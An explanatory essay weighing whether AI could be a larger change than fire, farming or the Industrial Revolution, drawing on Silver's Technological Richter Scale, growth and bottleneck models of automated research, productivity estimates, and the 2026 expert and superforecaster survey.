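This makes average levels misleading. Suppose a technology is equally likely to end up at level 8 or level 10, so its average level is 9. If level 8 has an effect of 1, then level 10 has an effect of 100. The average effect is 50.5, which corresponds to level 9.7. Most of the expected effect would come from the higher outcome even if it were fairly unlikely.

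Silver's levels are judgements, with no unit such as dollars or lives, whereas an earthquake's magnitude is measured with instruments. Some of his placings are easy to dispute. In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects most strongly to Silver's placing of the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s, above the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz would give it a low 6 at best, and it lost badly to various level-6 inventions in polls he ran online. He also thinks credit cards could plausibly be an 8, questions their place below social media, and wonders whether Silver should compress the lower levels to make more room at the top.

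Mowshowitz defends the microwave by citing Claude's estimate that it has saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time, compared with a total market value of about $2 trillion for cryptocurrencies. The first figure adds up decades of benefits, while the second is what investors would pay for an asset today, so the two aren't directly comparable. But counting the time an invention saves is close to Fogel's method, and it gives people something more definite to argue about than a level.

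The scale's main advantage is that people can apply it to almost anything, including technologies whose effects are still in the future. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, experts considered level 8 the most likely for AI by 2040.

### How the rankings differ

| Technology | Effect on yearly growth | Long-run welfare charts | Silver's level |
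| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fire | Too slow to detect | Before the records begin | 9 |
| Farming | Tiny | Mostly before the records, possibly a fall | 9 |
| Electricity | 0.3 to 1 point in the 1920s | Part of the rise since 1800 | 8 |
| Computers and the internet | 1.79 points in 1996–2001 | Part of the rise since 1800 | 8 (the internet) |
| Nuclear weapons | Negligible | Visible only in military power | 9 |

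A very large change, such as farming, can have almost no yearly effect. The world's population grew perhaps 200-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1800, which is about 0.045% a year, or roughly an eighth of steam's peak contribution to British productivity growth. Yet few of today's eight billion people could eat without farming. Fire is a more extreme case, because people have used it for hundreds of thousands of years.

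Silver puts nuclear weapons at level 9 because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity, though he admits that their effect on daily life is hard to see. He is counting expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of a war that kills four billion people amounts to 40 million expected deaths, not far below the 50 million or so who died in the Second World War. At 0.01%, the figure drops to 400,000, so the rank of nuclear weapons depends on a probability that nobody knows.

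### Three ways to go wrong

One common mistake is to compare a forecast for AI with the completed history of an older technology. Mowshowitz wrote in 2024 that AI was already certain to reach at least level 8, while conceding that it had not yet had as much effect as the inventions at level 7. He may turn out to be right, but his rating relied on effects AI had not yet had, while electricity's rating of 8 reflects more than a century of effects. It is just as unfair to compare AI's early effects with an older technology's completed history. In 1800, three decades after Watt's patent, steam was worth a fifth of one per cent of British GDP, so a small effect from AI within a few years of ChatGPT is little evidence of its eventual size.

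A fairer comparison looks at technologies at the same age, or sets the whole history of steam beside a range of forecasts for AI. Even then, people would disagree about which past technology AI is likely to resemble. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether advanced AI will transform society are mainly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technology, and less about the AI systems themselves. They seem right about much of the dispute, though better evidence on what AI can do should narrow it.

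Comparing one invention with a bundle of them is also misleading. The "Industrial Revolution" in the long-run charts includes steam power, spinning machines, railways, and everything that came later, such as vaccines, fertiliser and antibiotics. By Crafts's figures, steam accounted for about a quarter of the growth in British output per worker between 1830 and 1870, and much less before that. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* suggests that people who use the Industrial Revolution as a yardstick for AI would think more clearly if they settled what it was.

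People easily make this mistake with Silver's scale because it is meant for single inventions but is used for much else. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* gives a 10 to the emergence of *Homo sapiens*, a species, and ranks it above the Industrial Revolution, which comprised many inventions. Its level-10 "AI" also covers many inventions, including capable robots and new materials. Someone could reasonably compare language models with the steam engine, or everything that follows from AI with everything that followed from industry. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, makes the broader comparison, and considers the rise of farming and the Industrial Revolution the closest analogues to AI if it replaces human labour in most fields.

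The remaining mistake is to credit a technology with everything that depended on it. AI needs electricity, which needed metalworking, which needed fire. If each of these gets full credit for what came later, AI can never be the largest change, however large its effects, because fire gets credit for them too. This method also counts the same output more than once. If a factory needs both steam engines and railways to produce $100 worth of cloth, giving each full credit brings the total to $200.

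Fogel's question about the alternative helps assign credit. If someone else would have invented the same machine ten years later, the inventor deserves credit for about ten years of its benefits. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann pointed out that engineers originally developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, so we can't credit steam alone for cheap cloth. But it would also be wrong to ignore all indirect effects, since Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that most of the railways' benefit came from factories that the railways helped to grow.

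### What can people measure now?

Economists can already estimate AI's social saving for particular tasks, such as translating a contract or answering a customer's question, by multiplying the fall in price since AI by the number of tasks now done. This can overstate the gain, because prices may fall so far that people buy things they would not have bought at the old price. For example, a company that now translates every internal email would not have hired people to translate them all. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, a hundredfold fall in price makes the social saving about 21 times the true gain.

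Growth accounting is also possible now, and many estimates of AI's effect on the economy rely on it. *Artificial intelligence and productivity* (Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio, 2021) treats AI as a combination of software, hardware and databases, only some of which official statistics measure. Early results could overstate AI's effect, because building data centres raises investment long before anyone knows how useful they will be. Early results could also understate it, because a firm that spends a year reorganising its work around AI may look less productive until the benefits arrive.

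Silver's scale needs no data, so anyone can use it today, but for AI it can only record a forecast. The long-run charts are the hardest to apply early. In the income estimates behind them, the world average rose from about $200 per person in 1800 to $300 in 1850, so income took about 80 years after Watt's patent to climb well above its old range. AI's effect could show up on the charts much sooner if it raises income faster. At 10% growth a year, income per person would double in just over seven years.

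Under Open Philanthropy's standard, AI could be transformative decades before most of its effects arrive if it more or less "locks in" a transition, as the Industrial Revolution's may have been all but guaranteed by 1810. This is a sensible way to think about causes, but it makes the claim that AI is transformative hard to check. In 1810, steam was adding about 0.02 percentage points a year to British growth, and nobody could have predicted the next two centuries of growth from that figure.

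## Is AI a larger change than fire, farming or industry?

AI has not yet changed human life as much as farming or industry did. It could, mainly because it can invent things itself, and faster invention would speed up change in everything else. How likely that is depends on how much research and ordinary work only people can do, and how long that remains true.

Someone who calls AI the largest change in history may mean that it already is, that it could be, or that it will be. Records of growth, health and daily life can show whether it already is. Showing that it could be requires only a mechanism by which it might happen and no known limit that rules it out. Showing that it will be, as Gates claimed in January 2026, also requires evidence that the mechanism is at work and that nothing is likely to stop it.

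### A tool that makes inventions

Fire gave people warmth and cooked food, and steam engines did the work of muscles. Writing let people store knowledge, and printing let them spread it. Fang, Tao and Li (2025) argue in *Closer to Language than Steam* that AI goes further because it can analyse what people know and generate new knowledge. Telescopes and computers also helped people make discoveries, but a person still had to choose the question and interpret the answer.

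In mathematics, AI now does much of this too. In November 2026 it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model, in papers dated 4 December, disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about four-dimensional shapes.

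AI may also become the first technology that adapts faster than people do. Second Thoughts points out that earlier inventions had a limited effect because they suited only some uses, while AI may eventually adapt to any task.

### Why growth sped up, and why it stopped speeding up

For most of history, a larger population had more people to think of improvements, and improvements such as better crops fed a larger population. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that, until the twentieth century, the world's population generally grew faster the larger it was, as one would expect from this loop. But it takes about 20 years to raise an inventor, and as families grew richer they chose to have fewer children, so extra output stopped producing extra people. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years.

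If AI can do research, money can buy researchers directly. Higher output pays for more computers, the computers run more AI researchers, and their inventions raise output again. A company can build a data centre in a year or two and then copy a trained model onto it almost at once.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a common equation for how researchers produce ideas:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

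Here A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, and α is a constant that sets the overall pace. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. If β is above 0, discoveries get harder as technology advances. When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate.

Jones and Tonetti take their values, λ = 1 and β = 3, from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. That study found that US research effort had grown by about 4% a year since the 1930s, so the equation gives technological growth of about 1.3% a year. Suppose AI made all research ten times as productive overnight but never improved again, while research effort otherwise kept growing at 4% a year.

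| Time after the improvement | Yearly growth of technology |
| --- | --- |
| Just before | 1.3% |
| Immediately | 13.3% |
| 1 year | 9.9% |
| 10 years | 3.4% |
| 25 years | 2.0% |

Growth jumps tenfold, then falls back because each discovery makes the next one harder. Technology ends up about 2.2 times as advanced as it would have been. Growth stays high only if AI's research effort keeps growing. If total effort grew by 30% a year, technology would eventually improve by 10% a year.

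*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a much faster case, in which effective research effort grows fivefold every year once AI does as much research as people. After a decade, technology would be about 50 times as advanced, which would take more than 300 years at the usual pace.

### The slowest task

Calculations like these treat research as a single activity, but it consists of many tasks, and the ones AI can't do limit how much it can speed up the whole process. If scientists spend five years finding a drug and five years testing it on patients, an AI system that finds the drug instantly only doubles the pace.

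Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, expresses this as a formula. In his main example, machines already do half of all research tasks and account for a third of research spending. He combines the tasks with a harmonic mean, an average in which the weakest performance counts most. He uses it because an earlier study of hundreds of scientific fields found bottlenecks of about that strength in the typical field. The table applies his formula to different degrees of automation.

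| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if research machines become 10 times as productive | Speed-up if they become infinitely productive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.7 times | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 4.1 times | 9 times |
| 90% | 14 times | 225 times |
| All | 22.5 times | No limit |

Benjamin Jones counts AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, because the Industrial Revolution raised growth to roughly 10 to 20 times its earlier rate. By his formula, even infinitely capable AI can't speed up progress that much until it takes over slightly more than half of the tasks that human researchers do now. Beyond that point, taking over more tasks helps much more than doing the same tasks better.

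The table is optimistic in assuming that microscopes and particle accelerators improve as much as AI does. If AI does only half of the machines' work, perfecting AI without giving it any human tasks speeds up research by 44%, compared with 125% in the first row. AI could enormously speed up mathematics and software design, which consist almost entirely of thinking, but drug development and particle physics depend on experiments.

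*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the number of tasks AI can do from the number of AI researchers a given amount of computing power can run. With bottlenecks as strong as in the table, AI that can do 90% of tasks raises research capacity to at most 100 times what human researchers could do alone, and AI that can do 99% raises it to at most 10,000 times. Research reaches this ceiling and slows down if AI comes to need less computing power but learns no new tasks. If AI learns new tasks but always needs the same computing power, the number of AI researchers stays fixed while discoveries get harder, and eventually the researchers can't keep up.

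### Six years or a century?

The same bottlenecks affect the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines did everything software does now with infinite productivity, US output would rise by only about 2%, because software makes up about 2% of the economy. Infinite productivity in half of all paid work, which makes up a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. Similarly, today's desktop computers have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but they haven't made anyone 100 million times as productive.

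Jones and Tonetti also simulate two futures. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe.

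Both simulations are fairly rough. To estimate how much work machines had taken over since 1950, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. The faster path also starts with growth of 4.2% a year in 2020, which the United States has not sustained since, so an acceleration like that would have to begin later than the simulation assumes.

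In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which an advance in one field makes research in others easier, and higher output pays for more research. If AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth in the model becomes explosive within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Davidson and colleagues base their simulation on recent trends in AI, whereas Jones and Tonetti, whose result is far less dramatic, rely on decades of slower automation.

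The size of the change depends heavily on whether AI can improve itself faster than further improvements get harder. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this with a number called r. If r is 1.2, doubling research effort eventually makes AI software 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as efficient. The same computers can then run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, and progress speeds up. If r is 0.8, the gain is only about 1.7 times, and progress fades. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but they had limited data, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

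Extra researchers also help only if they can divide up the work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that standard growth models are wrong to assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. Epoch AI thinks automated research would probably still cause a technological explosion, but that it might take longer.

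Fully automating production may be a surer route to explosive growth than speeding up research. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including building more machines, while automating research alone might not be enough. Second Thoughts imagines 10,000 robots landing on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and doubling their number every year for ten years, then every six months. By 2075 there are about ten trillion of them. Ceres has no building permits and no workers to displace, so many of the obstacles that slow automation on Earth don't apply there.

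These models give good reason to think AI could be a larger change than industry, because they require only that machines eventually do nearly all tasks, not any new law of physics. They are much less useful for predicting when this would happen, because their estimates range from six years to a century or more depending on the assumptions about the hardest tasks. Nobody has measured how hard those tasks are for AI.

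### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and spreading those products through society. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a company that trains a new language model and builds a legal research tool on it, but still has to persuade law firms to change how they work.

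Benchmarks can make AI look closer to practical use than it is. A model that passes a bar exam can answer exam questions, but lawyers also interview clients and take responsibility for mistakes. In a later paper, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards science AI agent reliability* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues propose measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task without error only 36% of the time, if the errors are independent and it doesn't correct them.

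Radiology illustrates the gap between what AI can do and how people use it. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016.

In a guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that one can't predict a technology's effects from the technology alone, because they depend on how people respond to it. Few people foresaw how many users would treat chatbots as companions, and the election manipulation that many expected did not happen.

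The argument that AI will spread slowly counts more against a sudden change than against a large one. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) lists major changes that spread slowly: writing took centuries, printing took decades, and the Industrial Revolution came in waves. Farming took thousands of years. If slow adoption ruled out AI as the largest change in history, it would rule out farming and industry too. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did, so "normal" is the wrong word.

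Slow adoption is also a weaker objection when the users are AI companies. Hospitals may need years to approve a new diagnostic system, but an AI company can use its newest model in its own research as soon as training ends. The invention loop could therefore start inside a few companies while most of the economy changed slowly.

### Plumbing, electricity and engines

The economic historian Robert Gordon judges technologies by how much they changed ordinary life. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that no other century improved American life as much as the one from 1870 to 1970, which brought electric light, running water, indoor toilets, cars and antibiotics. He cites an 1886 estimate that a housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year to carry about 36 tons of water. Running water ended that work, which was a one-time improvement.

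In a 2012 thought experiment, Gordon offered a choice between two options. You could keep the technology of 2002, including a laptop, internet shopping, running water and indoor toilets, or have everything invented since, including the smartphone, but have to carry your water home and use an outdoor toilet. He expected almost everyone to choose the first option, and most people would probably still give up chatbots before plumbing.

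The test is persuasive about what AI has done so far. But AI is still new, and an American asked in 1890 to give up either electricity or oil lamps might well have kept the lamps, since few homes had electricity. The test also doesn't account for what AI could invent. If AI led to cures for most diseases, it would affect daily life as directly as clean water did.

Gordon also forecast in the 2016 book that US output per hour would grow by about 1.2% a year between 2015 and 2040. It has grown almost twice as fast since mid-2022, so his forecast looks too pessimistic so far, whether or not AI is the reason.

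### Acemoglu's estimate of 2024

The best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect comes from Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would take on by the average cost saving on each.

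| Input | Acemoglu's value |
| --- | --- |
| Share of US tasks exposed to AI, weighted by pay | 19.9% |
| Share of those that firms can profitably automate within ten years | 23% |
| Average saving in the total cost of those tasks | 14.4% |
| Gain in productivity after ten years (0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144) | 0.66% |

That is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year figure to about 0.53%, because the early evidence came from easy tasks and many of the others would be harder for AI.

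All three inputs reflect the AI of 2024 or earlier, and events since have probably raised them. The first came from judgements made in 2023 about which tasks a language model could speed up, before agents could complete long pieces of work alone. The second came from a study of computer vision, which often required a firm to pay for its own custom system, whereas a firm can now use one general model for many tasks. The third relied on experiments with early writing and customer-service tools, which saved about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost, so this became a saving of 14.4% of the total.

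Nobody has settled on new values for the inputs, but the result depends heavily on them. Doubling each input multiplies the result by eight, giving a gain of 5.3% over ten years, or about half a point a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices in 2024 and arrived at 0.7 points a year. So even the higher estimates for AI are about the size of electricity's effect on American growth in the 1920s, which was well short of the largest change in history.

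But the formula counts only savings on existing tasks, not new inventions. Fisher and Severini note that Acemoglu deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead and was sceptical of longer forecasts about AI's effect on research. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl contrast Acemoglu's view with Charles Jones's to show how far economists are from agreement. Oettl (2026) writes in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that the two leading views differ on whether AI helps to produce knowledge at all. AI's results in mathematics have shown that it does, at least to some extent, so a new estimate would have to include research. How much research would add to the estimate depends on the slowest tasks.

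### Is AI already the largest change?

AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. The PC and the internet had reached comparable figures of about 20% and 30% three years after their mass-market launches. In *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023.

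The comparison is somewhat biased in AI's favor, because a new user needed only a phone or computer they already owned, whereas the first PC buyers had to spend thousands of dollars. Many people also use AI only a little. Bick and colleagues estimated that workers used it for less than 6% of all working hours in 2025.

US productivity growth has risen, but not to an unprecedented rate. The economist Chad Syverson (2026) calculates that output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5% in the 2010s. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported growth of 2.1% over the previous year. Output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, when businesses were adopting the internet. If the faster growth lasts ten years, Americans will be about 7% richer than they would otherwise have been.

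It isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to AI. Growth picked up before companies were spending much on AI, and business formation had already risen during the pandemic. Syverson finds that industries using more AI have tended to improve more, but the pattern is weak enough that it could be chance. Retail is the main exception, since it improved a lot while using little AI. Leaving retail out more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson warns against dropping an inconvenient case.

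If AI caused even a quarter of the extra 0.7 points a year, it would have added about 0.7% to output per hour in four years, roughly the gain Acemoglu expected in ten. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment.

Official figures may understate AI's effect while firms reorganise, because statisticians count the wages for that work as a cost but don't count the better organisation as output. The figures may overstate the effect later, when firms benefit from this unrecorded asset. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Syverson and two colleagues found that, with earlier technologies, the period of understatement could last well over a decade. Modest figures therefore don't prove that AI's effect is modest, but the J-curve doesn't make them evidence of a large effect.

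Investment in AI is very large in dollars. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Their plans for 2026 total as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Adjusted for inflation, AI spending in 2025 was about 15 times the peak of the Apollo programme and 25 times that of the Manhattan Project, according to Second Thoughts.

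The ranking changes when spending is measured as a share of the economy. The $740 billion equals a little over 2% of US output, and some of it goes abroad or has nothing to do with AI. Railway building took about 7% of Britain's national income at its peak in 1847, and the Second World War took around 40% of America's. Spending also reflects what investors expect from AI rather than what it has achieved.

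By these measures, AI is not yet the largest change in history, or even since 1990. Productivity growth was stronger during the internet boom than it has been so far with AI, and farming and industry changed how almost everyone spent their days.

### Has the invention loop begun?

An economist can expect slow gains from AI and still think it will be the largest change. In a January 2026 essay, Charles Jones wrote that AI "will likely be the most important technology we have ever developed", though he expects its effects on growth to be modest for a decade or two (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). In the version published by that summer, he called it the most transformative technology "of the modern era", which no longer ranks it above fire or farming.

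The best evidence that AI will surpass earlier technologies would be AI that improves AI. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI's ability to do this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task, and AI's efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is direct evidence that AI can do part of the work of improving AI, but it doesn't show that AI research as a whole has become 2.3 times as fast, because researchers also have to decide which problems matter and wait for large models to train.

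A major discovery can also have little immediate use. Theorists had long believed that the time a computer needs to tell whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero must grow roughly with the square of the list's length. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, published by Alman and Vassilevska Williams in October 2026, is based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. One of its results lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. This overturned a standard assumption of the field, but for a list of a million numbers it would save only about 1% of the steps, even if each step took no longer than before.

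Software shows that AI can speed up one part of a job without increasing the finished output as much. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). One would expect roughly these figures if writing code had been 36% of the work behind a release and AI had sped up nothing else: 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) is about 1.3. Even if writing code took no time, releases would rise to only 56% above their original level. For a larger increase, AI would also have to speed up design, testing and review, and people would have to want the extra software.

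## Can the largest change in history be recognised in advance?

Nobody can yet know whether AI will be the largest change in history, but people can estimate how likely it is. In spring 2026 a large panel of experts gave AI roughly a one in three chance of at least matching farming or the Industrial Revolution by 2040, and a one in nine chance of surpassing both. Sceptics think such odds are far too high, because people in every age like to believe their own time is special.

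The essayist Freddie deBoer turned this suspicion into a rule in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024). Astronomers assume that Earth has no privileged place in the universe, and deBoer wants people to presume the same about their own time. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years. If they last another 50,000, someone who lives to 100 will be alive for one 3,000th of human history, or 0.033% (deBoer mistakenly wrote 0.33%). He accepts that a person could live in the most important period of history, but thinks that anyone who believes they do needs extraordinary evidence.

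### Years, people or progress?

The figure of one in 3,000 assumes that the most important period is equally likely to fall in any century. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes that assumption in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He points out that humanity's closest brush with destroying itself, which he takes to be the Soviet false alarm of 1983, happened in deBoer's lifetime. Treating all centuries as equally likely would give that a one in 3,000 chance, even though people in 184,500 BC had no nuclear weapons with which to destroy themselves.

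Alexander's argument is that different kinds of event follow different clocks.

| What the event follows | Example | Chance that it falls in a given modern lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar years | The largest asteroid strike | 0.03% |
| Number of people | The greatest playwright | 7% |
| Technical and economic progress | The greatest invention so far | 15% |

The 7% is the share of all people ever born who are alive now, a figure deBoer also gives. The 15% comes from measuring growth during deBoer's lifetime. World output rose from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year in that time, so two thirds of all growth in dollars happened within it. Alexander considers that misleading. A new tractor that raises a harvest from 10,000 bushels to 10,100 adds more grain than early farmers did by going from 10 to 100, but it is obviously a smaller advance. He therefore counts proportional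 growth, and estimates that about 20% of it happened in deBoer's lifetime. The same calculation for total factor productivity, the measure people usually cite to show that progress has slowed, gives about 15%.

His 15% estimate is for the greatest single advance so far. He doubles it to 30% for a change as large as farming or industry, because there have been two such changes.

Alexander's estimates depend heavily on where the record starts. World output tripled in deBoer's lifetime. If that was 20% of all proportional growth, output has tripled only five times, from about $500 billion, which is closer to the world economy of 1500 than to that of the first farmers. If instead we start before farming, and assume five million people each produced $800 worth of goods a year, output has grown 30,000-fold. That is more than nine triplings, so deBoer's lifetime contains only 11% of the proportional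 growth. The chance that at least one of two great changes falls in such a lifetime is then 1 − 0.89², or 21%, which is lower than Alexander's 30% but still hundreds of times higher than deBoer's figure.

DeBoer argues that growth slowed sharply about 50 years ago, and that the inventions of roughly 1830 to 1970, such as sanitation, electricity and flight, did far more for people than the iPhone. He may well be right, but the argument counts against his own rule. Those 140 years are less than 0.05% of his 300,000 years. Someone who applied the rule in 1900 would have dismissed the idea that they lived in an exceptional time, and by deBoer's account they would have been wrong.

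His decision to count the future is easier to defend. If the population stays at 8 billion and people live to about 80, another five trillion people will be born over the next 50,000 years. Those alive today would then make up 0.16% of everyone who ever lives, not 7%. Future people need to be counted when judging whether this is the most important century of all, since that means comparing it with every century still to come, but not when judging whether AI is the largest change in history so far.

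### The hinge of history

In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, the philosopher William MacAskill asks which time is the most influential, meaning the time when a given amount of money or effort can do the most good over the long run. A time of very large change need not be influential in this sense. The Industrial Revolution transformed living standards, but a philanthropist in 1780 could hardly have known how to steer it.

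MacAskill starts from a prior probability much like deBoer's. If humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, there will be 10,000 centuries, and any one of them has a 0.01% chance of being the most influential. He also argues that because people have kept gaining knowledge and wealth, a philanthropist a century ago might have done better to save money for us to spend, and we might do better to save ours for our descendants. He accepts that the present is unusual, since people live on only one planet and the economy grows far faster than it did for most of history. He thinks this makes our time more influential than most, but probably not the most influential.

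The philosopher Toby Ord, on whose reasoning Alexander loosely based his reply, objected to giving every century the same prior chance of being decisive. He argued that a decisive century is more likely to come early. Extinction, for example, can happen only once, and no century after it can matter to humanity.

In his 2021 essays on the "most important century", Holden Karnofsky calculated that if the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 10⁷⁰ times its present size, roughly the number of atoms in the galaxy. So growth can't continue at today's rate for even a twentieth as long as humanity has already existed. Karnofsky also estimated that AI capable of causing a change as large as the rise of farming or industry had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060.

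Karnofsky's calculation is a good answer to the view that the present is an ordinary time. But it singles out a period of several thousand years, not this century, and growth could fade away without another revolution ever happening. It also concerns output, not knowledge. The physicist David Deutsch argues that knowledge can grow without limit, in which case every generation will be near the beginning, and being early is no sign that a generation is special. The case for this century therefore depends mostly on Karnofsky's forecast for AI.

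### How much evidence would be enough?

Strong enough evidence can overcome a low prior probability, which is why Alexander calls priors "easy-come, easy-go". The chance that a random person is born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but someone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should be nearly certain that the birth is in Los Angeles.

The strength of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this number gives the new odds. The table shows how strong the evidence has to be for each prior in this debate.

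| Prior probability | Strength needed to reach 50% | Strength needed to reach 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% (MacAskill's starting point) | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| 0.033% (deBoer, corrected) | 3,000 | 27,000 |
| 7% (by population) | 13 | 120 |
| 15% (Alexander, greatest advance) | 6 | 51 |
| 30% (Alexander, as large as farming or industry) | 2.3 | 21 |

Several years of 20% growth in the world economy would probably be enough evidence to convince anyone, since nothing like it has ever happened. Excitement among technologists is much weaker evidence. Suppose they always announce a historic change when one is coming, but also announce one for a tenth of the technologies that turn out to be ordinary. Their announcement would then multiply the odds of a historic change by ten, raising Alexander's 15% to 64% but deBoer's 0.033% to only 0.33%.

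People have missed large changes and have also predicted changes that never came. Some of the best economists of their time missed the largest economic change on record, even after it had begun. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, seven years after James Watt patented his steam engine, and Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo wrote while factories were spreading across Britain. All three expected growth to run into limits, and none foresaw two centuries of rising incomes. In 1954, by contrast, Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". People still pay for electricity, and nuclear power supplies about 9% of it worldwide.

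### What forecasters expect by 2040

The best survey evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. The institute regularly questions AI scientists, economists, industry employees and policy researchers, as well as members of the public and about 60 "superforecasters", who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to predict where AI's effect on society by 2040 would fall on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where each level has ten times the effect of the one below.

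On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 (alongside electricity), 24% to level 9 (alongside farming) and 11% to level 10 (which the survey illustrated with the rise of humans). That leaves 30% for level 7 or below. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers (34%, 23% and 8.5%), while the public expected less change.

| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
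| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These means cover people who answered both times. The scale is logarithmic, so a rise of 0.39 corresponds to about 2.5 times the effect. But of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

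Most of the experts don't think AI will be the largest change in history by 2040. Farming and fire are at level 9, so AI would clearly exceed them only at level 10. A panelist could give a low answer for 2040 and still expect AI to transform the world by 2080. The panel as a whole seems to allow for this, since its median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AI can outperform even very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

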